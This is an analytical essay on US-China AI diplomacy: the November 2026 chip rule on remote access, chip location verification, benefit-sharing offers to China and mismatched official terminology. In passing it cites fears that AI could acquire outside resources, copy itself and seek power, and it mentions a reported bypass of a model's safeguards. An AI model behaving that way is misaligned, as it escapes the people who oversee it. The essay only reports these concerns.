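The chip rule of 16 November 2026 is a recent test of how far risk measures can be separated from export controls. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips, but many rented time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the United States restricted exports to China.

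Whether an exporter needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) depends on who uses the data centre. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. These companies may use up to 12 million units of computing power, measured as "aggregate total processing performance". To calculate this, BIS doubles each chip's peak rate of multiplying and adding numbers, multiplies the result by the length of those numbers in bits, and adds up the figures for all the chips. National Law Review estimates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 334 of the newer B200s, would exceed the limit. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings.

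Sellers must also find out who rents the chips and who owns those customers. If a data centre won't tell them, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a violation. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), data centres that already supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. Governments that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains.

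BIS justified the rule by saying that foreign actors could use advanced computing power to develop weapons of mass destruction faster, carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset the military balance. The first two are catastrophic AI risks, so the case for an American export rule is now much the same as the case for a safety proposal. A Chinese official who reads both could reasonably ask whether the rule and the proposal have the same purpose.

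The details of the rule don't settle this. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent dangerous uses. But a Chinese company that wants to train a translation model faces the same licensing requirement as one training a hacking tool. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS also removed an earlier control on exporting model weights. The government had already said it would not enforce that control, so little changed in practice, but a terrorist would need the weights to run a dangerous model.

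Data centres inside the United States are another gap. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover chips installed there, because they have not left the country. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle and Google's cloud businesses. The gap is hard to explain if the rule's only aim is to deny China computing power, though it may only reflect the limits of export law, which deals with goods that go abroad.

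### Beijing's reply and the Shenzhen meeting

Two Chinese ministries responded to the rule on 17 November. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to control companies abroad, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. In these reports, neither ministry identified the agreement or threatened to leave the AI dialogue.

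The commerce ministry had been milder in June, when it responded to an American move against loopholes in the chip controls. According to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, the ministry asked Washington to correct its practices but did not mention countermeasures. Chinese companies had less at stake in June because BIS (2026) guidance of 31 May had let legitimate data centres keep using their chips until further notice.

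The November rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In the Chinese account, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, but neither president mentioned chips. Xi came closest when he said that disagreements the two countries could not resolve immediately "should be constructively managed", as quoted in Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). In an article that also covered the meeting, Global Times raised the chip rule through a scholar, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, who said that the United States had to take concrete steps to address the problem it had created. Readers could therefore see that China had not accepted the rule, even though the newspaper reported no argument between the presidents.

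The Americans separated AI risk from export controls less clearly. In the same CNBC interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement on military AI and said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the chip rule, and Politico reported that Bessent had pushed it through. Bessent is also the American chair of the AI dialogue, so Chinese negotiators who discuss AI risk with him are dealing with the official responsible for the newest chip controls.

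In November, the same negotiators handled AI risk and export controls but put them in separate documents, and neither government is known to have made a promise about enforcement. AI risk still stayed on the agenda, which suggests that separate documents are enough for a general statement of concern. But this was an easy test, because the presidents only had to repeat an aim they already shared, and both had reasons to want a calm meeting. Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump's party had just lost seats in Congress, and he wanted China to buy more from American farmers. Their trade truce was due to end on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times.

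In a second case, in August 2026, China restricted exports of drone parts to the United States and penalised six American organisations after American curbs on Chinese telecoms, drones and other products, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained*. A month later, China began the AI dialogue. So Chinese officials can retaliate over technology and still discuss AI risk, at least when a presidential summit is approaching.

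It is also too early to judge the effects of the November rule. No public evidence shows whether China delayed the November round of the AI dialogue because of the rule. If it did, separation has already failed. The 90 days for existing data centres end in mid-February 2027, when Chinese companies may start to lose computing power. If China then retaliated with trade measures but still sent a delegation to discuss AI, that would be much better evidence that the two subjects can be separated.

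The timing of the rule may be poor evidence of what Washington wants from the AI talks. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the timing to the controversy over Jensen Huang, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, amid allegations of Chinese espionage that China rejects. Chen Hong of East China Normal University also blamed pressure within American politics, though he still considered the rule containment. If they are right, Chinese officials need not see the rule as a deliberate insult to Xi. But then even an American negotiator who sincerely wants to keep chips out of the AI talks may be unable to prevent the next scandal from bringing them back in.

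### Keep them apart, trade them or keep the controls?

Arms control coexisted with export controls during the Cold War, but a treaty that limited AI training may be harder to separate from them. From 1949 the United States and its allies jointly restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. These controls were still in force when the superpowers agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972 and to destroy a whole class of them in 1987. The Soviet Union built its own missiles, so the treaties did not have to count goods that the West was withholding. A treaty on AI training would probably have to count chips, which the United States withholds from China.

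Others would ease export controls in exchange for risk measures. The United States has already bargained with China over export controls. In September 2025 it extended restrictions on blacklisted organisations to companies they owned at least half of. Less than two months later, after trade talks with China, it suspended this rule for a year, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask why Washington will bargain over a security rule to improve trade but not to reduce the risk of an AI disaster.

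Trading export-control relief for safety measures would give China a reason to withhold measures it might otherwise adopt for its own benefit. The exchange could also be hard to reverse, since China could stop testing its models at any time and the United States could not recall chips already delivered. Rented computing power would be easier to trade because the operator can cut it off, but the November rule restricts such rentals.

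Supporters of the controls want to keep them whatever happens in the talks. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as a way to keep chips out of the wrong hands and protect American leadership in AI. Only the first of those aims is necessarily about risk. The best safety argument for controls is that fewer developers would be able to train dangerous models, and those developers would be easier to watch. That argument is weaker if controls encourage China to build its own chips, because Washington would then know less about Chinese computing power and have less control over it.

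Finally, some people think separation is impossible while chips are the main way to control AI. The Chinese government itself tends to connect risk measures with export controls. *China voices opposition to US new export rules* (Mo, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Guo said an earlier chip rule was meant to deprive China and other developing countries of technological progress. The November rule strengthens this argument. To enforce the rule, BIS needs to know how much computing power each data centre supplies, which data centres work together and who their customers are. Inspectors would need much the same information to enforce a treaty on training runs, so the United States is already building part of a verification system, but only to monitor its rivals.

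The argument is convincing for limits on training, but not for every risk measure. Neither a hotline nor a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions requires anyone to count chips, so separate documents may be enough for measures like these. A limit on training would also need a promise about how each government may use the information inspectors collect.

### A chip that reports its location

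Hardware verification is the hardest case because the same device could verify compliance with a treaty and enforce export controls. In a location check, for example, a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. It cannot be in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer unless someone had copied its key.

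An inspector could use this check to confirm that the chips a country had declared were still in the data centres it had named. An American export officer could use it to find smuggled chips. But the check would do little to enforce the November rule, because a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents is where it is supposed to be. The officer would need to know who was using it. A treaty inspector would also want to know how it was being used, such as whether it was one of thousands training a large model. The more useful a device is for checking a treaty, the more it could reveal to someone enforcing export controls.

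The dispute over Nvidia's H20 shows how suspicious Chinese officials can be of controls built into chips. In May 2025 the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on advanced chips before export. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. That July the Trump administration's AI plan recommended exploring location checks.

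On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia's representatives to explain alleged "backdoors" (hidden ways for outsiders to gain access) in the H20 chip and to provide supporting documents. The regulator mentioned the American proposals and said that, according to US experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained such features.

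Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, said they had no kill switches or spyware either, and argued that building them in would help hackers and hostile governments. In December 2025 the company said it had developed software that could show which country a chip was in, but that customers could choose whether to install it.

Even if the Chinese regulator was bargaining or promoting domestic chips, American lawmakers had given it a plausible reason to worry. Their proposals were meant to stop smuggling but also made it harder to suggest the same technology for an arms control agreement. The terms for selling the H200 to China may have added to its suspicion. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) says each product must first be independently tested in the United States, and the rule in the Federal Register (2026) applies this to every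 shipment. American officials want to make sure the chips are no more powerful than permitted, but a Chinese security officer might see the testing as an opportunity for tampering.

### Could the two countries build the device together?

One remedy is for engineers from both countries to design the device together and publish the design. They could leave out any way to switch off a chip, since inspectors do not need that ability. They could also put the device on the cables between the chips instead of inside the chips, so that Chinese engineers would not have to trust a component inside an American processor.

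Britain and Norway tried something similar with nuclear weapons. From 2007 they worked on a device that could confirm whether a sealed container held the expected radioactive material without revealing details of the warhead. It measured the radiation but showed inspectors only a green or red light. The warhead's owner needs to be sure that such a device leaks nothing, and the inspector that the owner has not rigged it. To check, the two sides can make several identical copies, and each can choose some at random to take apart, leaving the others for use.

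Taking a copy apart is less reassuring when the device contains a modern chip. Engineers would struggle to find a malicious change among billions of transistors, and a later software update could alter a device that was safe when examined. Older, simpler components would be easier to check, but might not keep up with the traffic in a large data centre. Britain and Norway are also allies, and their inspectors were practising on a mock warhead.

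Even a perfect device would show inspectors chips that China was not supposed to have. When a journalist asked about an American investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of illegally passing Nvidia chips to China, Guo said only that China's position was consistent, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美擬限制中國遠程使用先進AI芯片，中國外交部斥長臂管轄* (2026). A Chinese company with smuggled chips would not declare them to an inspector if it or its suppliers could be penalized. A treaty would therefore need an amnesty for chips already in China when it took effect. American officials would dislike this, partly because it could encourage smugglers to hurry before the deadline.

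China might also doubt that the amnesty would last. BIS had long told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export. In November it said a rule from 2023 already applied to some of these arrangements and invited companies that had broken it to report themselves. A Chinese lawyer would want any promise about treaty data written into American law, where a later administration could not reinterpret it so easily.

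Where the United States installed the devices would also matter. As an export control, Cotton's bill covers only chips that leave the country. Under a treaty, the devices would also have to monitor American data centres and chips made by Chinese companies such as Huawei. Chinese officials could easily see whether Washington was willing to accept this, but American companies would probably resist letting a partly Chinese device monitor their most valuable computers.

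## What benefits could be offered to a near-peer?

If an agreement puts inspectors or monitoring devices in Chinese data centres, Chinese officials will ask what China gets in return. One answer is benefit-sharing, which means giving other parties access to technology, money, knowledge or influence in return for, or alongside, risk measures. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things a country could share: resources for building AI (such as compute and data), access to finished AI systems, and money made from AI.

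### A bargain for countries that are far behind

In the standard bargain, the leading country shares some of what it has, and the others accept limits or safety rules. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Montreal Protocol's fund both work roughly like this. Most proposals for a similar bargain on AI are designed for poorer countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative", partly to bring advanced AI to societies that could not afford to develop it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes benefit-sharing as an incentive for states that are not at the forefront of AI.

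It is not obvious how China would fit into these proposals. Dennis and colleagues list China and the United States among the countries that would share the benefits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects adversaries such as China to stay outside a non-proliferation deal for AI, without access to leading chips.

Scher and Thiergart imagine a very different bargain. In their scenario, an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and the United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war unless American development slows down. The United States accepts monitoring and might also give China the previous generation of models or a payment from American economic growth. The leader accepts limits, and may also provide the benefits, because China is strong enough to threaten it. The scenario is extreme, but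 it shows why the standard bargain may not suit a near-peer.

### When is an offer worth accepting?

An offer has to be worth more to the recipient than what it could build or buy alone, after allowing for the chance that the giver withdraws the offer. That added value also has to exceed what the recipient would lose by accepting whatever restraint the giver wants in return.

Suppose a leader offers two countries a year's access to an AI model worth 100 points. Country F is far behind and could build a model worth 10 points. Country N is a near-peer and could build one worth 80. Both think there is a 30 percent chance that the leader will cut them off at the start of the year. A country that relies on the offer neglects its own developers, so if it is cut off, its own model is worth half of what it could have built. All these numbers are invented.

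| | Country F | Country N |
|---|---|---|
| Value of building alone | 10 | 80 |
| Value if the offer lasts (70 percent) | 100 | 100 |
| Value after a cut-off (30 percent) | 5 | 40 |
| Expected value of relying on the offer | 71.5 | 82 |
| Most it would give up in return | 61.5 | 2 |

F would gain from the offer unless it thought a cut-off was about 95 percent likely, but N would stop gaining once the chance of a cut-off passed one in three. N would also give up more under most restraints, because it has a frontier programme to restrain.

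N could do better by using the leader's model while keeping its own developers at full strength. It would still have 80 points if the leader cut off access, so its expected value would rise to 94, minus the cost of both. A careful near-peer will therefore often accept part of an offer and keep developing its own models, which leaves the leader with much less influence than it hoped to gain.

### How near a peer is China?

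Chinese AI models are close to American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* (December 2025) said that China had proved it could build models that rivalled the leading American ones. The measured lag depends on the tests used, and comparisons of released models may understate it if American companies keep better ones for themselves.

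China is much further behind in chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that Chinese chips still cannot match all the capabilities of Nvidia's H200, introduced in 2023. Chinese manufacturers also make far fewer chips. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that in July 2025 Congressman John Moolenaar expected China's leading chipmaker to produce 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors that year, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. Moolenaar wanted tighter export controls, and his estimate for China assumed that production had not grown since 2024.

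Prices are better evidence of how much Chinese companies want foreign chips. One of CNA's sources said that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

China needs the least help with applications. The Atlantic Council notes that Chinese companies have plenty of data from widespread use of AI, and that China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024. In the example's terms, China resembles N in models and applications but is closer to F in chips, so advanced chips should be the most attractive American offer.

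### The H200 sales

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and the formal rule followed in January. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, a company could sell China no more than half of what it sold to American customers for use in the United States. Exports could not reduce the supply available to Americans, buyers had to carry out compliance checks, and the United States took a 25 percent charge. Washington asked for no AI safety measures, so the sales test whether China valued the chips, not whether it would accept restraint in exchange for them.

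The first two figures below come from WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* and cover both the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. The rest come from CNA and cover only the H200.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to Chinese-linked companies | More than 3.4 million |
| Washington had approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
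| Beijing might allow in total, according to a July report | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |
| Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained | About 10,000 |

Chinese companies wanted more chips than they got. Alibaba alone sought about 950,000, and Washington approved 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nonetheless said on 20 November that there had been a "paucity of orders from the Chinese" for H200s as they tried to build their own chips, The Straits Times reported.

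American delays kept sales low at first. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that by May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy chips but none had received any. Hundreds of thousands of chips were later waiting in Hong Kong, which the American delays cannot explain. CNA's sources say Beijing was withholding approval for large imports.

Chinese officials had been considering limits from the start. In December 2025 they asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and weighed requiring importers to buy Chinese chips too, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. By July, CNA reports, they wanted companies to train models on H200s but preferably run the finished models on Chinese chips.

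This guidance explains how Beijing kept purchases down, but not why. Beijing may have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. Eastland (2025) reported in *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance* that White House adviser David Sacks believed China wanted to support Huawei. She also reported that China was considering up to $70 billion in incentives for its chip industry.

Another reason for Beijing's caution is fear that its chip supply could be cut off. Washington's reversal over the H20 in 2025 showed how quickly US policy could change. In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping even licensed H200s to China without giving a reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The halt came too late to explain Beijing's earlier caution, but it shows that the caution was sensible. A few days later, Trump said he would accept selling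 China no chips at all, KJZZ reported.

Beijing probably limits imports both because it fears losing supply and because it wants to protect domestic industry. A long-term guarantee of supply would help show which motive matters more. If Chinese officials still limited imports with a guarantee in place, protection of domestic industry would be the better explanation.

Sacks said that selling China "not the best but lagging chips" was also partly meant to take market share from Huawei, an aim that Beijing had good reason to dislike. On the containment reading, the United States was using the offer to keep China dependent. Anyone offering chips in return for safety measures would have to overcome that suspicion, even if the chips were better and carried no charge.

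### Access to frontier models

China would gain less from access to American frontier models because its own are close behind. If the lag is seven months, the previous generation that Scher and Thiergart imagine sharing might be no better than what Chinese developers already have. The newest models would be more useful, particularly for writing software. But Anthropic already refuses to serve companies under Chinese control, and American developers worry that Chinese rivals will distill their models.

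The United States could also withdraw the access almost immediately. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order did not single out China. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company switched off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

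Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor software flaws. The government may have known more than it told the company. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known American use of export control powers against a particular frontier model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

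One 18-day suspension is weak evidence about the risk of a permanent one. Still, if companies in allied countries could lose access overnight, a Chinese company could hardly expect better treatment. Whether the order was justified would matter little to a hospital or bank whose software had stopped working.

An American negotiator could make a cut-off less likely by promising six months' notice, listing the permitted reasons for one, and depositing money that the recipient would receive if the United States broke its word. In the worked example, reducing the chance of a cut-off from 30 to 10 percent would make N willing to give up as many as 14 points, up from 2. But the United States would then find it harder to act if it discovered someone using the model to plan an attack. Giving China the model's weights would remove the fear of a cut-off altogether, but the United States could never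 take them back.

### Does sharing increase the danger?

Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit-sharing can spread dangerous capabilities and encourage developers to race. This objection is stronger when the recipient is a near-peer. A country with no frontier developer can do little with a few thousand extra chips except run other people's models, whereas Chinese developers could use them to train a more powerful model. The Atlantic Council called access to advanced compute the one true American advantage. If the American lead gives developers more time to work on safety, then giving up some of that lead in exchange for China's restraint would reduce the time that the restraint was meant to provide.

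Those who favour selling chips reply that China will make its own anyway, and that American sales slow that effort. The H200 case gives this argument little support, because Beijing limited imports while continuing to back its own chipmakers.

Governments can share safety techniques without sharing everything else. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares four areas of research by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose secrets or create opportunities for harm. It finds that research on verifying agreements and on shared safety procedures may be suitable for cooperation. It advises more caution about sharing tests for weapons-related capabilities, as do Guest and Williams.

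Safety tools have the advantage that the United States cannot withdraw them once Chinese engineers have learned the methods. They are less useful for bargaining, because China has its own safety researchers and could develop many of the tools itself. The United States would also hurt itself by withholding a method that could prevent an accident at a Chinese laboratory. Sharing such methods freely therefore makes more sense than demanding a concession for them.

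### Markets, rules and status

Access to the US market could be a valuable offer because China cannot secure it alone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a system in which countries would restrict trade in AI products with states not certified as meeting common standards. On a smaller scale, the United States could let Chinese companies sell AI services to American businesses if their models passed agreed tests. China could give American companies similar access, so that companies in both countries would have a reason to defend the agreement.

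The difficulty, again, is that the United States could withdraw the benefit. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see it banned. Business Today reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list of companies linked to the Chinese military in February 2026, withdrew the listing, and then restored it in June. A Chinese executive would be unwise to accept expensive safety duties in exchange for access to a market that could close so easily. American officials would also reasonably worry that a Chinese AI service might handle sensitive data.

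A share in setting the rules may be a better offer. China can write its own rules through its new organisation in Shanghai, but it cannot get American developers to follow them. The two governments could agree that neither would change a common safety test without the other's consent. This would not give China any chips, and the United States could not withdraw from it quietly. American officials would lose some freedom to act, though, and China might use its veto to keep a test weak. To limit that danger, the agreement could let either side add a stricter test for its own developers after a deadline.

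Recognition as an equal is another thing China cannot provide for itself. Offering it requires no compute, but a sentence praising China as an equal power commits the speaker to nothing, so Chinese officials would learn more from being given an equal vote. But recognition could make it harder for Beijing to claim the lighter duties of a developing country.

None of this would fully compensate China for giving up a large advance in AI. In return for slowing down, China might most want the United States to slow down too.

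### China as a provider

China also offers benefits to other countries. In September 2024 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented an AI capacity-building plan at the United Nations, promising ten training courses and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. That December, China and Zambia launched a group of UN members to promote cooperation on AI capacity-building. Chinese companies also release many open-weight models, which developers in poorer countries can use without paying for access.

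These offers serve China's interests as well as the recipients'. Dennis and colleagues note that either leading power might share benefits to build alliances, and that powerful countries could use such sharing to pressure weaker ones. Trump administration officials have promoted American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence. Competition can give other countries more choice, as long as neither power makes them give up the other's technology.

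A joint offer to developing countries would treat China as a fellow provider. Washington and Beijing could, for example, help Kenya set up a laboratory to test American and Chinese models in Swahili. Kenya would get equipment and training, and would agree to report serious incidents and protect sensitive test material. It would remain free to buy from either country. Neither Washington nor Beijing would control the laboratory, and each would learn from it how the other's models performed.

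The United States and China set a modest precedent in 2012, when they began jointly training young Afghan diplomats although they disagreed about much else. Such programmes are cheap and do not require either country to restrain its own AI. They could give officials from both countries some practice in carrying out an AI agreement, but they would not persuade China to accept limits on AI training.

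If the two governments divided the work by country, each would probably steer its share to its own companies. A common fund would make that harder, especially if the recipients decided what to buy.

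## Which words should a proposal use?

When Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 that their officials should meet to discuss AI, each government chose its own name for the dialogue when announcing it. Neither had to accept the other's name, and the agreement stood. A proposal that restricts anyone needs more precise language than a dialogue does, because its words determine who must do what.

### One dialogue with two names

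On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that official American documents would now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and that he hoped other countries would adopt the name, etnet reported. He thought "artificial" made intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He meant the new name as praise. In the same speech he repeated his opposition to regulating AI, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported.

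After Xi's visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". It said the two presidents had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government's list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), instead included a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Apart from the name, the two passages are nearly identical.

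Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports that China neither confirmed nor denied this. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson, who said only that China attached importance to the American position and respected "their choice of the term". In the Chinese original, on the website of the Communist Party journal Qiushi, the spokesperson called the American term a *tifa*, the usual word for an official formulation. The Party chooses its own *tifa* with great care, and respecting the American one does not mean adopting it.

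The reply was courteous to Trump without requiring China to rename anything. Adopting his term would have looked like deference to a foreign president, and contradicting the White House a day after a state visit would have been rude. The two governments could keep using different terms because they had published separate texts and the dialogue's work didn't depend on its name. Rediff noted that in November Bessent was still using "SI" and Xinhua was still using "AI".

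American and Chinese negotiators have used translation in this way before. In the English text of the communiqué that established diplomatic relations in 1979, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses *chengren*, which can also mean "recognizes". The communiqué has lasted 47 years, although the two sides still dispute what the United States conceded. The English and Chinese versions of unofficial texts can differ too. The delegates whom the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations helped bring together in 2025 called their recommendations a "Consensus Agreement" in English and a "consensus memorandum" in Chinese, which sounds less binding.

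Using two names becomes a problem when it changes what a duty covers. Safety researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses it to mean all AI. In a glossary by Chinese experts, "SI" is short for swarm intelligence. If American officials came to use the channel only for superintelligence in the researchers' sense, while Chinese officials used it to report any serious AI failure, the Americans would receive warnings they considered irrelevant. Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear what kinds of incidents would justify using the channel.

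The two texts also give different dates for the next meeting. The Chinese text has "in November 2026" and the American one has "by November 2026". The Korea Times took the American phrase to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, while etnet translated it as "before November".

### What the official Chinese terms mean

Much of China's official vocabulary for AI risk comes from a few documents. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The standards committee TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and helped produce version 2.0 a year later. China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025.

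| Chinese term | Literal meaning | Source document | Nearest Western term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全 (*anquan*) | Safety or security | Framework, 2024 and 2025 | AI safety and AI security |
| 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*) | Safe and controllable | Action Plan, 2025 | Human oversight |
| 发展和安全并重 (*fazhan he anquan bingzhong*) | Equal weight to development and security | Initiative, 2023 | Balancing benefits and risks |
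| 以人为本 (*yi ren wei ben*) | Taking people as the root | Initiative, 2023 | Human-centred AI |
| 智能向善 (*zhineng xiang shan*) | Intelligence directed towards good | Initiative, 2023 | Beneficial AI |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 (*shizhong chuyu renlei kongzhi zhi xia*) | Always under human control | Initiative, 2023 | Human control |
| 防范失控 (*fangfan shikong*) | Guarding against loss of control | Framework 2.0, 2025 | Preventing loss of control |

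*Anquan* probably causes the most confusion, because it can mean either "safety" or "security". In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to show that it would concentrate on crime and national security, but the usual Chinese translation of both names is the same. The official English version of the 2024 framework translates *anquan* as "safety" in the title and "security" in the principles.

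*Anquan* also covers political content. In its 2024 security requirements for generative AI, TC260 listed violations of "core socialist values" among the risks. A Chinese regulator could therefore treat a chatbot's criticism of the Party as an *anquan* problem, which no Western government would want to help solve. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has a different worry, warning that "AI security" should not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A proposal can avoid both problems by naming the harm, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

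In Chinese industrial policy, *kekong*, or controllable, can also mean that China does not depend on foreign suppliers. In 2014 the banking regulator told Chinese banks to make 75 percent of their information technology "secure and controllable" by 2019. Foreign companies feared that the rule would shut them out, and the regulator suspended it in 2015. An American who praises "controllable AI" may mean that people can switch a model off, while a Chinese official may also hear support for buying Chinese chips.

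Chinese officials can use the phrase "equal weight to development and security" to resist a restriction as easily as to justify one. The phrase may still seem harmless, because Western governments also weigh benefits against risks. The order of the words can vary with the audience. China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, but its Chinese name puts development first.

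"People-centred" and "for good" are the easiest terms to borrow because they require little of anyone who uses them. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation spoke of "putting people first" and of keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). In a speech published by Fudan University, a foreign ministry official hoped AI would develop in a "positive, benevolent direction". Few people would object to either statement, but neither would help a regulator decide whether a laboratory may train a particular model.

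"Human control" is a more useful term. Biden and Xi used it in their 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons. At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that AI should be "always under human control", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Chinese experts also warn in the 2024 framework that losing control might involve AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and seeking power. Many Western safety researchers share these fears.

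### Two glossaries instead of one

Early in their dialogue, the Brookings and Tsinghua experts realised that they lacked shared definitions, so each team wrote a glossary, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains. In Munich in February 2024 they discussed the first six entries, mostly military terms such as lethality, unmanned systems and autonomous weapons. According to Brookings, they compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had published instead of trying to agree on common definitions, which would have hidden the differences they wanted to find.

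The work later moved to AI risk. At a meeting in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The next round included discussion of concepts and terms related to "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*. The Tsinghua team reports that each side had published three reports on terminology by June 2026.

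The term "autonomous weapon" shows why this was worth doing. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Chinese glossary quotes a 2022 paper in which the Chinese government divided autonomous weapons into "acceptable" ones that countries should regulate and "unacceptable" ones that they should ban. Its criteria for an unacceptable weapon include that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it can learn to do things its makers did not expect. The government objected to broader limits because they could harm countries' legitimate defence.

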